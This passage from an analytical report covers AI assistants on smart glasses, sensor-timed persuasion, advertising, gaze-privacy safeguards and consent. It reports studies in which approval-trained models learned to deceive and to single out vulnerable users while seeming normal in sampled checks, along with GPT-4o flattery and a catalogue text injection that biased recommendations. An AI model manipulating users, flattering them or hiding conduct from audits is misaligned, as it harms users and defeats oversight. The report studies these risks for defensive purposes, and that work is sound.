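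Learning from sales alone is also slow. Suppose that a wearer accepts about half of all offers, and that one tactic raises this by *δ*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the assistant must try each of two tactics about this many times:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 3.92 / δ²

A test would need about 390 offers with each tactic to detect an advantage of ten percentage points, which would take nine months at 20 offers a week. At that rate, detecting an advantage of 2.3 points, the size of the gaze-timing effect on students' moral choices, would take about 14 years.

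A company with a million wearers could collect data on the same number of offers in under ten minutes. It would quickly learn which tactics work on people in general, as online shops already do by testing different versions of a page. Rosenberg expects the system to learn what works on each individual too. Starting from what worked on similar people would speed this up. Otherwise, the system would need bodily reactions that predict purchases well enough to replace months of sales data, and it is not yet known whether such reactions exist.

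### Premise 3: whether adapting increases influence

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that chatbots can change opinions, but that knowing about the person adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults. Most talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models with a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34 points compared with a control group. The team then measured what else made a difference:

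| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Talking with GPT-4o instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 2.94 points |
| Picking each reply with software trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 points |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Using ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 points |

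The team personalised the arguments by giving models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions by training them with details such as age, gender and party. No version added more than one point.

The first row of the table gives more support to Rosenberg's argument. A chatbot can respond to objections, which a written message can't, so the conversation was already a simple influence loop. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a chatbot can make many more arguments in that time than fit into 200 words. The models' persuasiveness rose with the number of checkable claims they made, by about 0.3 points per claim, so some of the advantage of conversation may come from the extra material and not from adapting to the person.

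Giving people true and relevant claims is rational persuasion, however well it works. But the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A shopper who hears 25 facts about a cereal in a few minutes can't check them at the shelf.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about personalisation. In this working paper, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents, human or AI, received basic personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than after debating a person. That would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, with 900 people, reported an increase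 of 81.2%, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.31). This doesn't show that personalisation made the difference, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The main comparison was also with human debaters, while Hackenburg's team compared personalised AI with the same AI working without personal data. A company deciding whether to collect more data about its wearers needs the second comparison, and the larger experiment estimates that difference much more precisely.

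Studies from 2026 haven't settled whether personalising a message makes it more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) attributes the field's conflicting results partly to researchers personalising messages in different ways, such as by people's starting opinions or demographics. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that asking whether personalisation works is less useful than asking which kind works best. Having personal data needn't make a system less persuasive if it can tell when a personalised message would fail and use a generic one instead.

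All these studies used facts about a person that stay the same throughout a conversation, whereas Rosenberg's claim is about reactions that change from one sentence to the next. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to his claim in *Sensed but Not Told*. Each of the 24 participants wore the HP headset for four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. They picked topics they had clear views on, such as AI ethics or the cost of living, and the chatbot argued against them for six to eight minutes.

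In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received a summary of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it got neither the data nor the instructions. Participants didn't know the chatbot could receive such data until the experimenter told them before the third conversation.

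| | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before disclosure, out of 7 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations in which opinion moved towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |
| Conversations in which opinion moved away | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |

These effects are large for such a small study. The odds that an opinion moved towards the chatbot's at all were 3.2 times higher with sensing on, though the data are compatible with a ratio between 1.5 and 6.8. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale.

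But the study can't show that the signals caused the difference, because the chatbot received the signals and the instructions together. Telling any chatbot to think about its listener's state and choose a tone might make it more persuasive, even if the signals were meaningless. A simpler explanation is that people may have found statements more convincing than rhetorical questions. In the transcripts, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off.

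An earlier check by the same team partly answers this objection. Four researchers compared replies that GPT-4 Turbo had written with and without the data and the instruction to use it. They identified emotion-based adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both, in 38 when it had the instruction alone, and in 7 when it had the data alone. The data therefore changed the replies, but the check does not show that the changes suited the listener, and Wei and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of accurate emotion recognition. A better test would give two chatbots identical instructions, but give one the listener's own heart rate and pupil data and the other someone else's. If both persuaded equally well, the listener's real reactions would have added nothing to the chatbot's persuasiveness.

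The third premise is well supported if it means that AI can persuade people in conversation. Tailoring arguments to fixed facts about a person seems to add little persuasive power, and the claim that tailoring them to bodily reactions adds much more is based on one experiment with 24 people.

### Premise 4: who profits

Meta already makes commercial use of what wearers say to its glasses. Meta (2025) announced that in most regions, from 16 December 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might later see adverts for hiking boots.

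The company's announcement doesn't mention glasses, but UploadVR's *Meta AI Data Will Be Used For Targeted Advertising From December* confirms that it covers Meta AI on smart glasses and Quest headsets. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Sell Targeted Ads Based On User Interactions With Chatbot*, this includes voice recordings, pictures and videos that the AI analyses from the glasses. A wearer who asks about an empty coffee jar could therefore see coffee adverts on Instagram. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using Meta AI.

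*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy counts prompts, the AI's responses, the actions people request and the feedback they give as interactions. On glasses, a record like this could include the suggestions a wearer turned down. *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) describes a setting that deals with a different use of the data. It lets wearers stop Meta from training its models on their photos and videos, and affects whether workers can review them.

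This falls well short of an influence loop. Meta uses the conversations to choose adverts that appear later in its apps, which is different from letting a sponsor change what the glasses say. Advertisers don't see the conversations, and Meta says it excludes topics such as health, religion and politics. Its announcement covers voice and text chats and doesn't mention gaze, which its camera glasses can't track.

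Meta has a financial motive to go further. UploadVR points out that Meta takes a 30% cut of sales in the Quest's app store but has no app store for its glasses, and expects any eventual profit from the glasses to involve adverts and services. When Meta announced its change, Google was not using conversations with Gemini to target adverts, but had not ruled it out.

ChatGPT comes closer to the market that Chaudhary and Penn predicted. In 2024 they called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality". By October 2026, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, and its adverts were available in 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). A language model interprets the conversation and proposes adverts, and an auction determines which ones appear and at what price (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The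 model infers the user's intentions over several turns (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cites three unnamed people who say that advertisers can now bid for ChatGPT ad space through software from two outside advertising firms.

This differs in two ways from the intention economy Chaudhary and Penn describe. First, OpenAI doesn't hand over the intentions it infers. Its system turns them into search queries that advertisers can't see, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Second, separate software selects the adverts, which appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says the adverts don't affect those answers.

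That separation ends when the user clicks an advert. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking. They are the nearest real product to Rosenberg's "virtual spokespersons", simulated characters that promote things in conversation. People choose to start talking to a Sponsored Agent and can tell who is paying for it, whereas Rosenberg's couple in the coffeehouse hide their sponsor and the fact that they are software.

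The stages of development are easy to confuse, so the table separates what companies do from what they have tested or patented and from what others only predict they will do.

| Practice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conversations with AI on glasses help select adverts in other apps | In use at Meta |
| A model infers intent from a chat, and advertisers bid for space below the answer | In use at OpenAI |
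| People talk to a sponsor's own chatbot | OpenAI announced a test in September |
| Advertisers pay when a wearer looks at an advert | In a patent that Google received in 2013 |
| The assistant adapts its argument to the wearer's pulse and pupils | Laboratory experiment |
| Sponsors bid to steer what a wearer will want later | Forecast |

Google's patent describes a head-mounted gaze tracker and proposes estimating emotional responses from pupil size. Thirteen years later, Google's new glasses have no known eye tracker, which is a good reason not to treat patents as product plans.

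A more basic objection is that advertisers can profit without manipulating anyone, by matching people with things they already want. If the assistant correctly guesses that a wearer needs coffee, the seller gains a customer. But an advertiser gains nothing from showing an advert to someone who would have bought the same brand anyway. Advertisers who measure this will pay more for adverts that change decisions, so a company that depends on advertisers will have a reason to get better at changing users' decisions. That is a reason to influence users, but not necessarily to manipulate them, because an advert can also change a decision harmlessly, such as by telling a shopper about a cheaper coffee.

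*Conversable Economist* doubts that any of this is fundamentally new, since Vance Packard described in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) how businesses and politicians manipulate people's desires. Chaudhary and Penn reply that AI could intervene earlier, while people are still forming their plans, and could influence "what they want to want". The history supports the fourth premise, because it shows that people have long paid to influence others in this way. It counts only against the idea that glasses would create a new motive for doing so.

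Chatbot advertising still brings in little money per user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users, which is less than a dollar per user per year. However, the advertising business was under 200 days old, and OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions. The fourth premise is established for what people say to an assistant, but it remains a prediction for gaze and pulse, because no company has announced that it sells influence based on these signals from wearers.

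### Premise 5: noticing and resisting

Whether wearers can notice the influence matters partly because it may determine whether the influence counts as manipulation. If manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues hold, then the first four premises show only that the assistant influences people for money, as a car salesperson does.

Rosenberg argues that wearers will be at a disadvantage that customers don't have with human salespeople. The assistant may have years of data about the wearer, who knows nothing comparable about it. It can respond to the wearer's emotions while displaying any emotion itself. It can also appear as a different character each time, so the wearer may think they are meeting someone new, while keeping a record of which tactics worked.

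There is some evidence that people don't notice this kind of influence. In the gaze-timing experiments, nobody reported a connection between their eye movements and the prompts. In Wei's study, even participants who knew about the sensing found it hard to identify, and one "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals.

That study is also weak evidence that a general warning may lower people's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness more than it reduces the chatbot's effect on their opinions. After the disclosure, the average persuasiveness rating fell from 3.24 in the second conversation to 1.96 in the third, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no sign that people's opinions moved less. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have affected the ratings, and 24 people are too few to rule out that the disclosure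 reduced the effect on opinions.

More specific warnings seem to work much better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained what it might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface. In early trials, the manipulation was so obvious that some participants noticed it on their own, so the researchers had to make it subtler for the main experiment.

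People can also resist persuasion without being warned about it. In 56 of the 93 conversations that Wei and colleagues could classify, opinions didn't change or moved away from the chatbot's position. Hackenburg's team found that 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion remained after a month. An assistant that the wearer uses every day could repeat its message before the effect faded, though the wearer would also have more chances to notice a pattern.

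The strongest version of the fifth premise, that wearers cannot resist, is therefore false. A weaker version is plausible: wearers often won't notice influence that depends on timing or on their bodily reactions, and the company responsible has little reason to point it out. The interface in Smith's experiment could show people which words were manipulative, but there may be no such words when an assistant speaks an ordinary sentence at a carefully chosen moment.

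### Manipulation that nobody planned

Rosenberg's influence loop begins when a sponsor sets a goal. An assistant could also learn to manipulate people if its makers train it to maximise something that seems harmless, such as how often wearers accept its suggestions or how long they keep talking to it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats manipulation that designers did not intend as a problem in its own right.

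The reward would cause the manipulation, as it does in software that keeps whichever interface sells most. Training an assistant only to get its suggestions accepted reinforces any phrasing that persuades the wearer, whether it is clear or makes them feel guilty or hurried.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive to get better feedback. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with most of the others. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Gaze and heart-rate data might help an assistant identify vulnerable people, but the experiment used no sensor data, and real people may not react as simulated users do.

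A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its existing protection against this behavior. Users noticed quickly because the flattery was blatant. They would be less likely to notice an assistant that had learned to suggest snacks whenever they sounded tired.

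Hackenburg's experiment is also relevant, although its models were explicitly told to persuade people. Training them to copy successful conversations didn't reliably make them more persuasive. The open-source models did become more persuasive when software chose each reply by predicting changes in belief, based on 56,283 earlier conversations. As the models became more persuasive, they also became less accurate, though nobody had asked them to make false claims. A shopping assistant that learned from sales could also become more persuasive and less accurate.

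This argument needs fewer of the five premises than Rosenberg's. The assistant doesn't have to read anyone's pulse, since a yes or no from the wearer is enough to train it, and no sponsor has to want manipulation. The maker could prevent much of the harm by measuring something better than acceptance, such as whether wearers still liked the purchase a month later. That would cost more and take longer, and the suggestion may also have shaped those later opinions.

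Outsiders can also influence wearers by paying for a place in the assistant's suggestions or by tampering with the information it relies on. A business that supplies its own assistant can write a hidden aim into its instructions. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with such aims steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots were not told which tactics to use.

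A seller who can't change an assistant's instructions may be able to change what it reads. In 2024 Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju added a carefully constructed string of text to the description of one coffee machine in an invented catalogue. The string made a language model much more likely to recommend that machine first. A shopper would see only the recommendation and have no reason to suspect the catalogue.

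Glasses extend this problem to physical objects, because their cameras capture writing. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an image-recognition model called CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. Newer models are harder to fool with a paper label. But a shopping assistant has to read packets and price tags, so it can't ignore text, and anyone who prints a packet chooses some of the words it reads.

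## Technical and design safeguards

A sensor records information about the wearer, software on the device interprets it, an app or data centre may receive it, and the assistant then uses it to generate a response. Designers can intervene at each stage, but most existing safeguards apply at the early stages and control who gets the data, so an assistant that already has the data can still use it to steer the wearer.

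### Limits on what apps can read

Of the four headsets that Maynard and colleagues compared, Apple's Vision Pro has the strictest rule on gaze. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy*, the headset doesn't share eye input with apps, websites or Apple itself. When the wearer pinches, the app receives their selection, but not what else they looked at. Apple's stated reason, quoted by AppleInsider, is that what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process".

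Buttons on Apple's Vision Pro light up when the wearer looks at them. The developer supplies two versions of a button, and the headset's own software switches between them outside the app. Apple told developers that the app therefore gets no information about where people are looking and can't use the effect to trigger an action. For example, a shopping app could make a cereal box light up when the wearer looks at it, but it couldn't count the glances or start a sales pitch in response.

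The rule also blocks apps that need gaze for good reasons. In *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, a developer asked Apple for gaze data for an app that helps people communicate without speech. Apple replied that the system doesn't expose gaze and suggested head tracking, which doesn't help someone who can't move their head. Apple makes an exception for software that streams images to the headset with the most detail where the user is looking. *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?* explains that this software needs special permission from Apple and receives eye data in a separate process that the main app can't read.

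Other companies leave more of the decision to the wearer. On Samsung's Galaxy XR, which runs Google's software, an app can request coarse or fine eye tracking. Meta's Quest Pro, an older headset, provides raw gaze data to apps with permission. Tech Policy Press' *where you look is personal* warned that companies were interested in using eye tracking for behavioural analysis and advertising. Permission prompts offer limited protection against these uses, because someone who allows eye tracking to play a game can't tell what the developer will later infer from it. This problem will become more pressing in spring 2027, when Meta's VR Glasses bring eye tracking to a much lighter device.

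Google's new glasses have no known eye tracker, so its rules for them concern the camera. Google published these rules on 12 November in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that when a wearer asks Gemini about a scene, Google keeps the camera images out of the wearer's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting. Apps must ask before they use the camera, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. Google's policy is much stricter than Meta's, which lets Meta target adverts using pictures from its glasses that its AI analyses.

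But images are only part of what an assistant learns. Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026) quotes a report that Gemini has access to the wearer's data and preferences, and that a wearer can glance at an event poster and have Gemini add the event to their calendar. Google's promise covers the picture of the poster, but it is less clear whether it covers the calendar entry, which would reveal much more to an advertiser.

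### Processing data on the device

If all processing happens on the glasses or phone, nobody can intercept the data on its way to a data centre or look it up there later. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about augmented reality with eye tracking in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*. Respondents were less comfortable when other people could see their data, which on-device processing helps prevent, and more comfortable when the use benefited them.

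The main drawbacks of running models locally are shorter battery life and lower accuracy. Small models can run on a phone or perhaps on glasses, but in Meta's goal-inference test they were much worse than large ones at working out what the wearer wanted. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a compromise in which a large model runs in a sealed part of a data centre. The connection relies on encryption and remote attestation, a check that the server is running the approved software. Pogorelec notes that Google hasn't yet brought this system to its glasses.

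Another compromise is to send a compressed summary instead of eye images, but the summary may still identify the wearer. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) points out that the representations a neural network learns often retain more information than they were meant to capture.

None of these arrangements protects the wearer from the assistant itself. Software on the glasses could detect that a shopper is tired, wait until they look at a sponsor's cereal, and then recommend it. All the gaze data would stay on the device, and the sponsor would learn only about the sale.

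Keeping eye data private does not in itself prevent a model from learning to infer intention or fatigue from it. *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022) describes a method that lets two parties contribute eye data to a shared model without revealing the data to each other. The thesis tested the method on estimating gaze direction and suggests extending it to detecting intention or fatigue.

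Public opinion may not push companies to address this. Bozkir's respondents were more comfortable with software inferring their alertness or stress than their identity or sexual preference. That makes sense if they were worried about exposure, but a seller choosing when to make a pitch would have more use for alertness and stress.

### Differential privacy

When data does leave the device, a company can add random noise to it first. Differential privacy is a way of choosing the amount of noise so that it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A program *M* satisfies it if the following holds for every set of possible outputs *S* and any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data:

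P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number *ε* is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. At 0.5, changing one person's data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, so the result reveals little about that person. A standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its average size, *b*, depends on the most that one person's data could change the answer, written Δ:

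b = Δ / ε

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, works well for statistics about many wearers but poorly for a personal assistant, which needs the individual information that the noise hides. Suppose a company wants to publish the average share of time that 1,000 shoppers spent looking at a certain cereal. One shopper can change that average by at most 0.1 percentage points, so with the privacy parameter *ε* set to 0.5, the average error is only 0.2 points. The same guarantee for a single shopper's figure, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, would produce an average error of 200 points.

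Data protected by differential privacy can remain useful if the privacy guarantee is weaker or the task is narrower. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil and Huang, 2018) tested the method on eye movements from 20 people in virtual reality. The method prevented software from identifying them or inferring their gender, while other software could still tell what type of document they were reading.

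Gaze data also has a property that weakens the standard methods: each reading is very similar to the one before. A tracker that takes 120 readings a second will record about 30 during a quarter-second fixation, all pointing at nearly the same spot. Suppose that software adds noise to each reading separately, with *ε* at 0.1. For one reading, the ratio in the guarantee is at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. But if the wearer had looked at a different jar, all 30 readings would have changed together, and for the whole fixation the limit is:

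e^(30 × 0.1) = e^3 ≈ 20

Someone with the noisy data could average the 30 readings, which would shrink the typical error by a factor of about 5.5. Restoring the original guarantee for the whole fixation would require 30 times as much noise on each reading. The software could instead choose one random offset and keep it until the eyes move. But people look back at the same objects, and each return would provide another sample to average.

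Later methods take these correlations into account. Bozkir and colleagues describe earlier work which found that doing so requires a lot of noise, but that a reasonable balance between privacy and usefulness is possible. They also cite a system by Li and colleagues that protected gaze data in real time while still letting users enjoy the virtual experience.

### Smoothing and downsampling

Simpler filters don't guarantee privacy, but they may remove the small quirks that make a person's eye movements recognisable. A system can smooth the readings or discard most of them. It can also round each gaze position to a grid, which *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) calls spatial downsampling. A grid square five degrees wide would cover about five centimetres at arm's length, so an app might not be able to tell which of two neighbouring jars the wearer was looking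 at.

*Real-Time Lightweight Gaze Privacy-Preservation Techniques Validated via Offline Gaze-Based Interaction Simulation* (Raju and Komogortsev, 2025) tested whether filters like these can hide identity and still let people point with their eyes. The study used recordings of 322 people from a laboratory tracker that took 1,000 readings a second. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise people from five-second stretches of eye movement, then tested whether it could match recordings of 59 people it hadn't trained on. By chance, it would match them correctly 1.7% of the time.

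The estimates of pointing accuracy come from a task in which people followed a jumping dot, with the dot treated as a button. The typical error in the table is the median for a median user. The bad-case error is one that a user with unusually poor tracking exceeds on one attempt in twenty.

| Treatment | People identified | Typical error | Bad-case error | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 0.62° | 12.9° | None |
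| Keep 100 readings a second | 82.5% | 0.59° | 9.4° | None |
| Keep 50 readings a second | 52.6% | 0.58° | 7.5° | None |
| Average the last 200 readings | 86.4% | 0.61° | 6.5° | 133 ms |
| Kalman filter | 88.1% | 0.61° | 11.8° | None |
| Add noise to saccades only | 39.1% | 0.62° | 15.1° | None |

Raju and Komogortsev favour the Kalman filter, which predicts the eye's next position from its recent movement and blends the prediction with the new reading. It adds no delay, but the network still identified the equivalent of 52 people out of 59 from the filtered data, compared with 57 from the raw data.

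The two lowest identification rates probably overstate the protection. The researchers tested the noise on saccades with a network trained on clean data, and one trained on noisy data might identify more people. They also caution that keeping only 50 readings a second may work because the network has less data. If so, someone could compensate by recording for longer. Many headsets take only around 100 readings a second, so ordinary devices may already provide much of the benefit of downsampling from 1,000.

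Most of the gaze filters that Raju and Komogortsev tested slightly improved both privacy and pointing, although they describe a trade-off between the two. The main drawback of smoothing was delay, and 133 milliseconds is a large part of a typical fixation. Adding ordinary random noise to every reading, however, ruined pointing, in some cases so badly that they couldn't measure it. The pointing figures come from a simulation, and no one used the filtered gaze to control anything. The figures are also optimistic, because the simulation counted whichever fixation landed closest to each dot, whereas a real headset has no advance information about which button the wearer wants.

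A filter that keeps gaze accurate enough for pointing can't hide what the wearer is looking at. The typical error in every row is about 0.6 degrees, or less than a centimetre at arm's length. An app might no longer recognise the wearer, but it could still record that an unknown person kept looking at the debt advert.

### Recovering protected data by other routes

Filtering one signal does little to protect someone's privacy if another signal still identifies them. Virtual reality headsets, for example, record both eye and body movements. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, found that protecting only some of these signals can leave people identifiable from the others. Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR*, have since designed privacy methods that handle gaze and body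 movement together.

Withholding gaze data from apps can also fail, because the headset's drawing speed can leak information about gaze. Some headsets save computing power by drawing in full detail only where the wearer is looking, a technique called foveated rendering. The graphics chip's workload then depends partly on the wearer's gaze. Apps can usually measure how fast the headset is drawing, because developers need this to keep the picture smooth.

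Maynard and colleagues showed that an app could use these measurements to estimate gaze without access to the eye tracker. The estimates were off by an average of 1.1 to 4.4 degrees across two headsets and a desktop computer, while headset eye trackers are typically off by 2 to 3 degrees. That is accurate enough to tell which large advert someone is looking at, though often not which line of text. The Vision Pro has the features that make this possible, but the headsets they tested were the Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4.

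Permission rules affect how much protection wearers have. On the Galaxy XR, an app needs permission for fine eye tracking before it can use foveated rendering, so the wearer has at least had a chance to refuse. On the Vision Pro, apps don't request access to gaze data, and the wearer gets no warning. Maynard and colleagues built software that detects such spying, with an F1 score of up to 0.99 in desktop tests, but they acknowledge that attackers could adapt to evade it. Giving apps less precise performance data might help, though it would also hamper honest developers somewhat.

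People near the wearer can get clues to where the wearer is looking without any access to the headset, because the head tends to turn slightly with the eyes. In *GAZELEAK*, Heo, Lee and Kim (2026) filmed themselves entering six-digit passcodes by gaze and pinch, then used their head movements to rank the possible codes. The right code was among the first ten guesses for 10 of 18 codes, and the Vision Pro allows up to ten failed attempts. But all three participants knew the purpose of the experiment, and none of one person's codes made the top ten. The study is early evidence of a risk, but it doesn't establish how often such an attack would succeed. Restricting apps' access to gaze data can't prevent the attack, though changing how people enter passcodes could make it harder.

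### Rules for how the assistant behaves

After all these stages, the assistant still has to decide what to do with its guess about the wearer. Android Developers advises developers to collect as little data as possible, discard it after processing, and keep the assistant concise and unobtrusive. Discarding data prevents a company from building up a record of someone's evenings over several months, but it also removes the kind of memory that let the EgoMemo system suggest improvements to people's routines. The guidance comes with no evidence from users.

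An assistant can present its guesses as possibilities, as Danry's reading assistant did, which makes wrong guesses easier to reject. But Danry's team didn't compare hedged guesses with confident ones, so their study can't show how much the wording helped.

Asking before acting limits the damage from wrong guesses. Satori asked for confirmation before starting its guidance, and Google's Sensible Agent waited for a nod or another signal. People liked both systems, but neither experiment included a version that acted without asking. Confirmation also protects poorly against manipulation, because an assistant that times its question to the wearer's gaze may influence the answer.

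A partial remedy is to make suggestions at times that don't depend on the wearer's gaze or mood. For instance, the assistant could show its sponsored suggestions together at checkout, so the wearer can compare them. Allergy warnings, however, need to come before the food goes in the basket.

Giving reasons for a suggestion can help wearers judge it. The best evidence for this is Smith's experiment, in which an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics greatly reduced the chatbot's influence, though the experiment didn't involve sensors. But a reason based on gaze can also make a suggestion more persuasive, and one of Danry's readers trusted the assistant more because it was specific. For example, telling a shopper "You looked at this cereal six times" might sell more cereal than giving no explanation. To warn the shopper, the assistant would also have to say that the manufacturer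 paid for the message and that a glance triggered it.

Wearers could also choose how often the assistant speaks. Experienced cooks who found Pro²Assist intrusive might welcome such a setting, but their complaints don't show that it would work. In the earlier rule for interruptions, the setting would change *C*, the cost of a wrong interruption. For the 20-cent coffee reminder, raising *C* from 5 to 40 cents would raise the confidence needed to speak from 20% to 67%. If the assistant also counted the shop's 75-cent commission as a benefit, the same change would raise the required confidence only from 5% to 30%. The wearer would notice fewer interruptions but might not realise how much the commission still affected when the assistant spoke.

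### Keeping sponsors away from the sensors

The most direct protection against sponsored manipulation is to keep gaze, pulse, camera and other sensor data out of the software that chooses adverts, along with any guesses based on that data, such as "tired" or "about to buy coffee". The software also wouldn't control when adverts appear, and commissions wouldn't affect the assistant's own suggestions.

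Google's promise about camera images and OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers each cover part of this separation, but neither company has published an experiment showing that it protects users from manipulation. The companies would bear most of the cost, though some wearers might miss a relevant offer or pay more for a device that brings in less advertising revenue.

Separation can fail even if everyone follows the rule on images. If the assistant detects an empty jar and adds "coffee" to the shopping list, an advertising system that reads the list is indirectly using what the camera captured. The restriction therefore also has to cover information from images that the assistant stores in its memory, which may be technically difficult once a note combines what the wearer said with what the glasses captured.

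Outsiders could test part of the separation between sensor data and advertising by giving the same assistant identical requests with different recordings of gaze and pulse, then comparing the adverts and their timing. Any consistent difference would show that the sensor data was influencing the adverts. Testers would need access to the system, which companies may not grant unless the law requires it.

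The safeguards differ in whom they protect the wearer from:

| Safeguard | Limits leaks to others | Limits manipulation by the assistant | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding gaze from apps | Yes, with gaps | No, if the assistant is part of the system | In use, effect on manipulation untested |
| On-device processing | Yes | No | In use, effect on manipulation untested |
| Differential privacy | Yes, especially for group statistics | Rarely, since it also blocks useful help | Small studies |
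| Smoothing and downsampling | Partly | No | Simulation on recorded data |
| Hedging and asking first | No | Partly | Included in tested assistants, but not tested separately |
| Explaining tactics and payments | No | Partly | Tested with a chatbot, not with gaze |
| Adjustable proactivity | No | Partly | Proposed |
| Separating sensors from adverts | Partly | Yes, for sponsored influence | Proposed, with partial company policies |

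Limits on apps prevent some manipulation, because an outside developer can't time a message to a glance its app never detects. But the company that makes the assistant usually controls the operating system too, and can exempt itself from the rules it sets for others. Even complete separation from advertisers wouldn't stop an assistant from learning manipulative habits if its maker trained it only to get suggestions accepted. Preventing that would require changing the training goal.

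## Consent, mental privacy and the law

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard as soon as it becomes expensive, so wearers who want lasting protection need it from the law. Privacy law relies heavily on consent, and in many cases a company may use personal data if the person agrees. This works tolerably well for a home address, because people know when they are giving it out and roughly what others can do with it. With gaze data, people know neither when they are giving it out nor roughly what others can do with it.

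### What a wearer agrees to

People can choose to look away from something, but they can't consciously control their gaze all day. Their eyes jump to a new spot about three times a second, mostly without any decision, and they can't directly control whether their pupils widen. A glance at a debt advert can therefore reveal money troubles that the wearer would have left off a form.

Consent also can't account for inferences that become possible only later. If a wearer allows eye tracking for selecting buttons, and a year later the company finds a way to estimate fatigue from the same readings, the wearer never had a chance to consider that use. Bozkir and colleagues cite a review of privacy policies that found that even those written specifically for headsets discuss eye images and gaze readings but not what could be inferred from them.

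Someone can know that their glasses contain a camera without expecting a stranger to watch the recordings. More than 70 people have sued Meta, claiming that workers hired to label data for AI saw their intimate images and videos, according to *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026).

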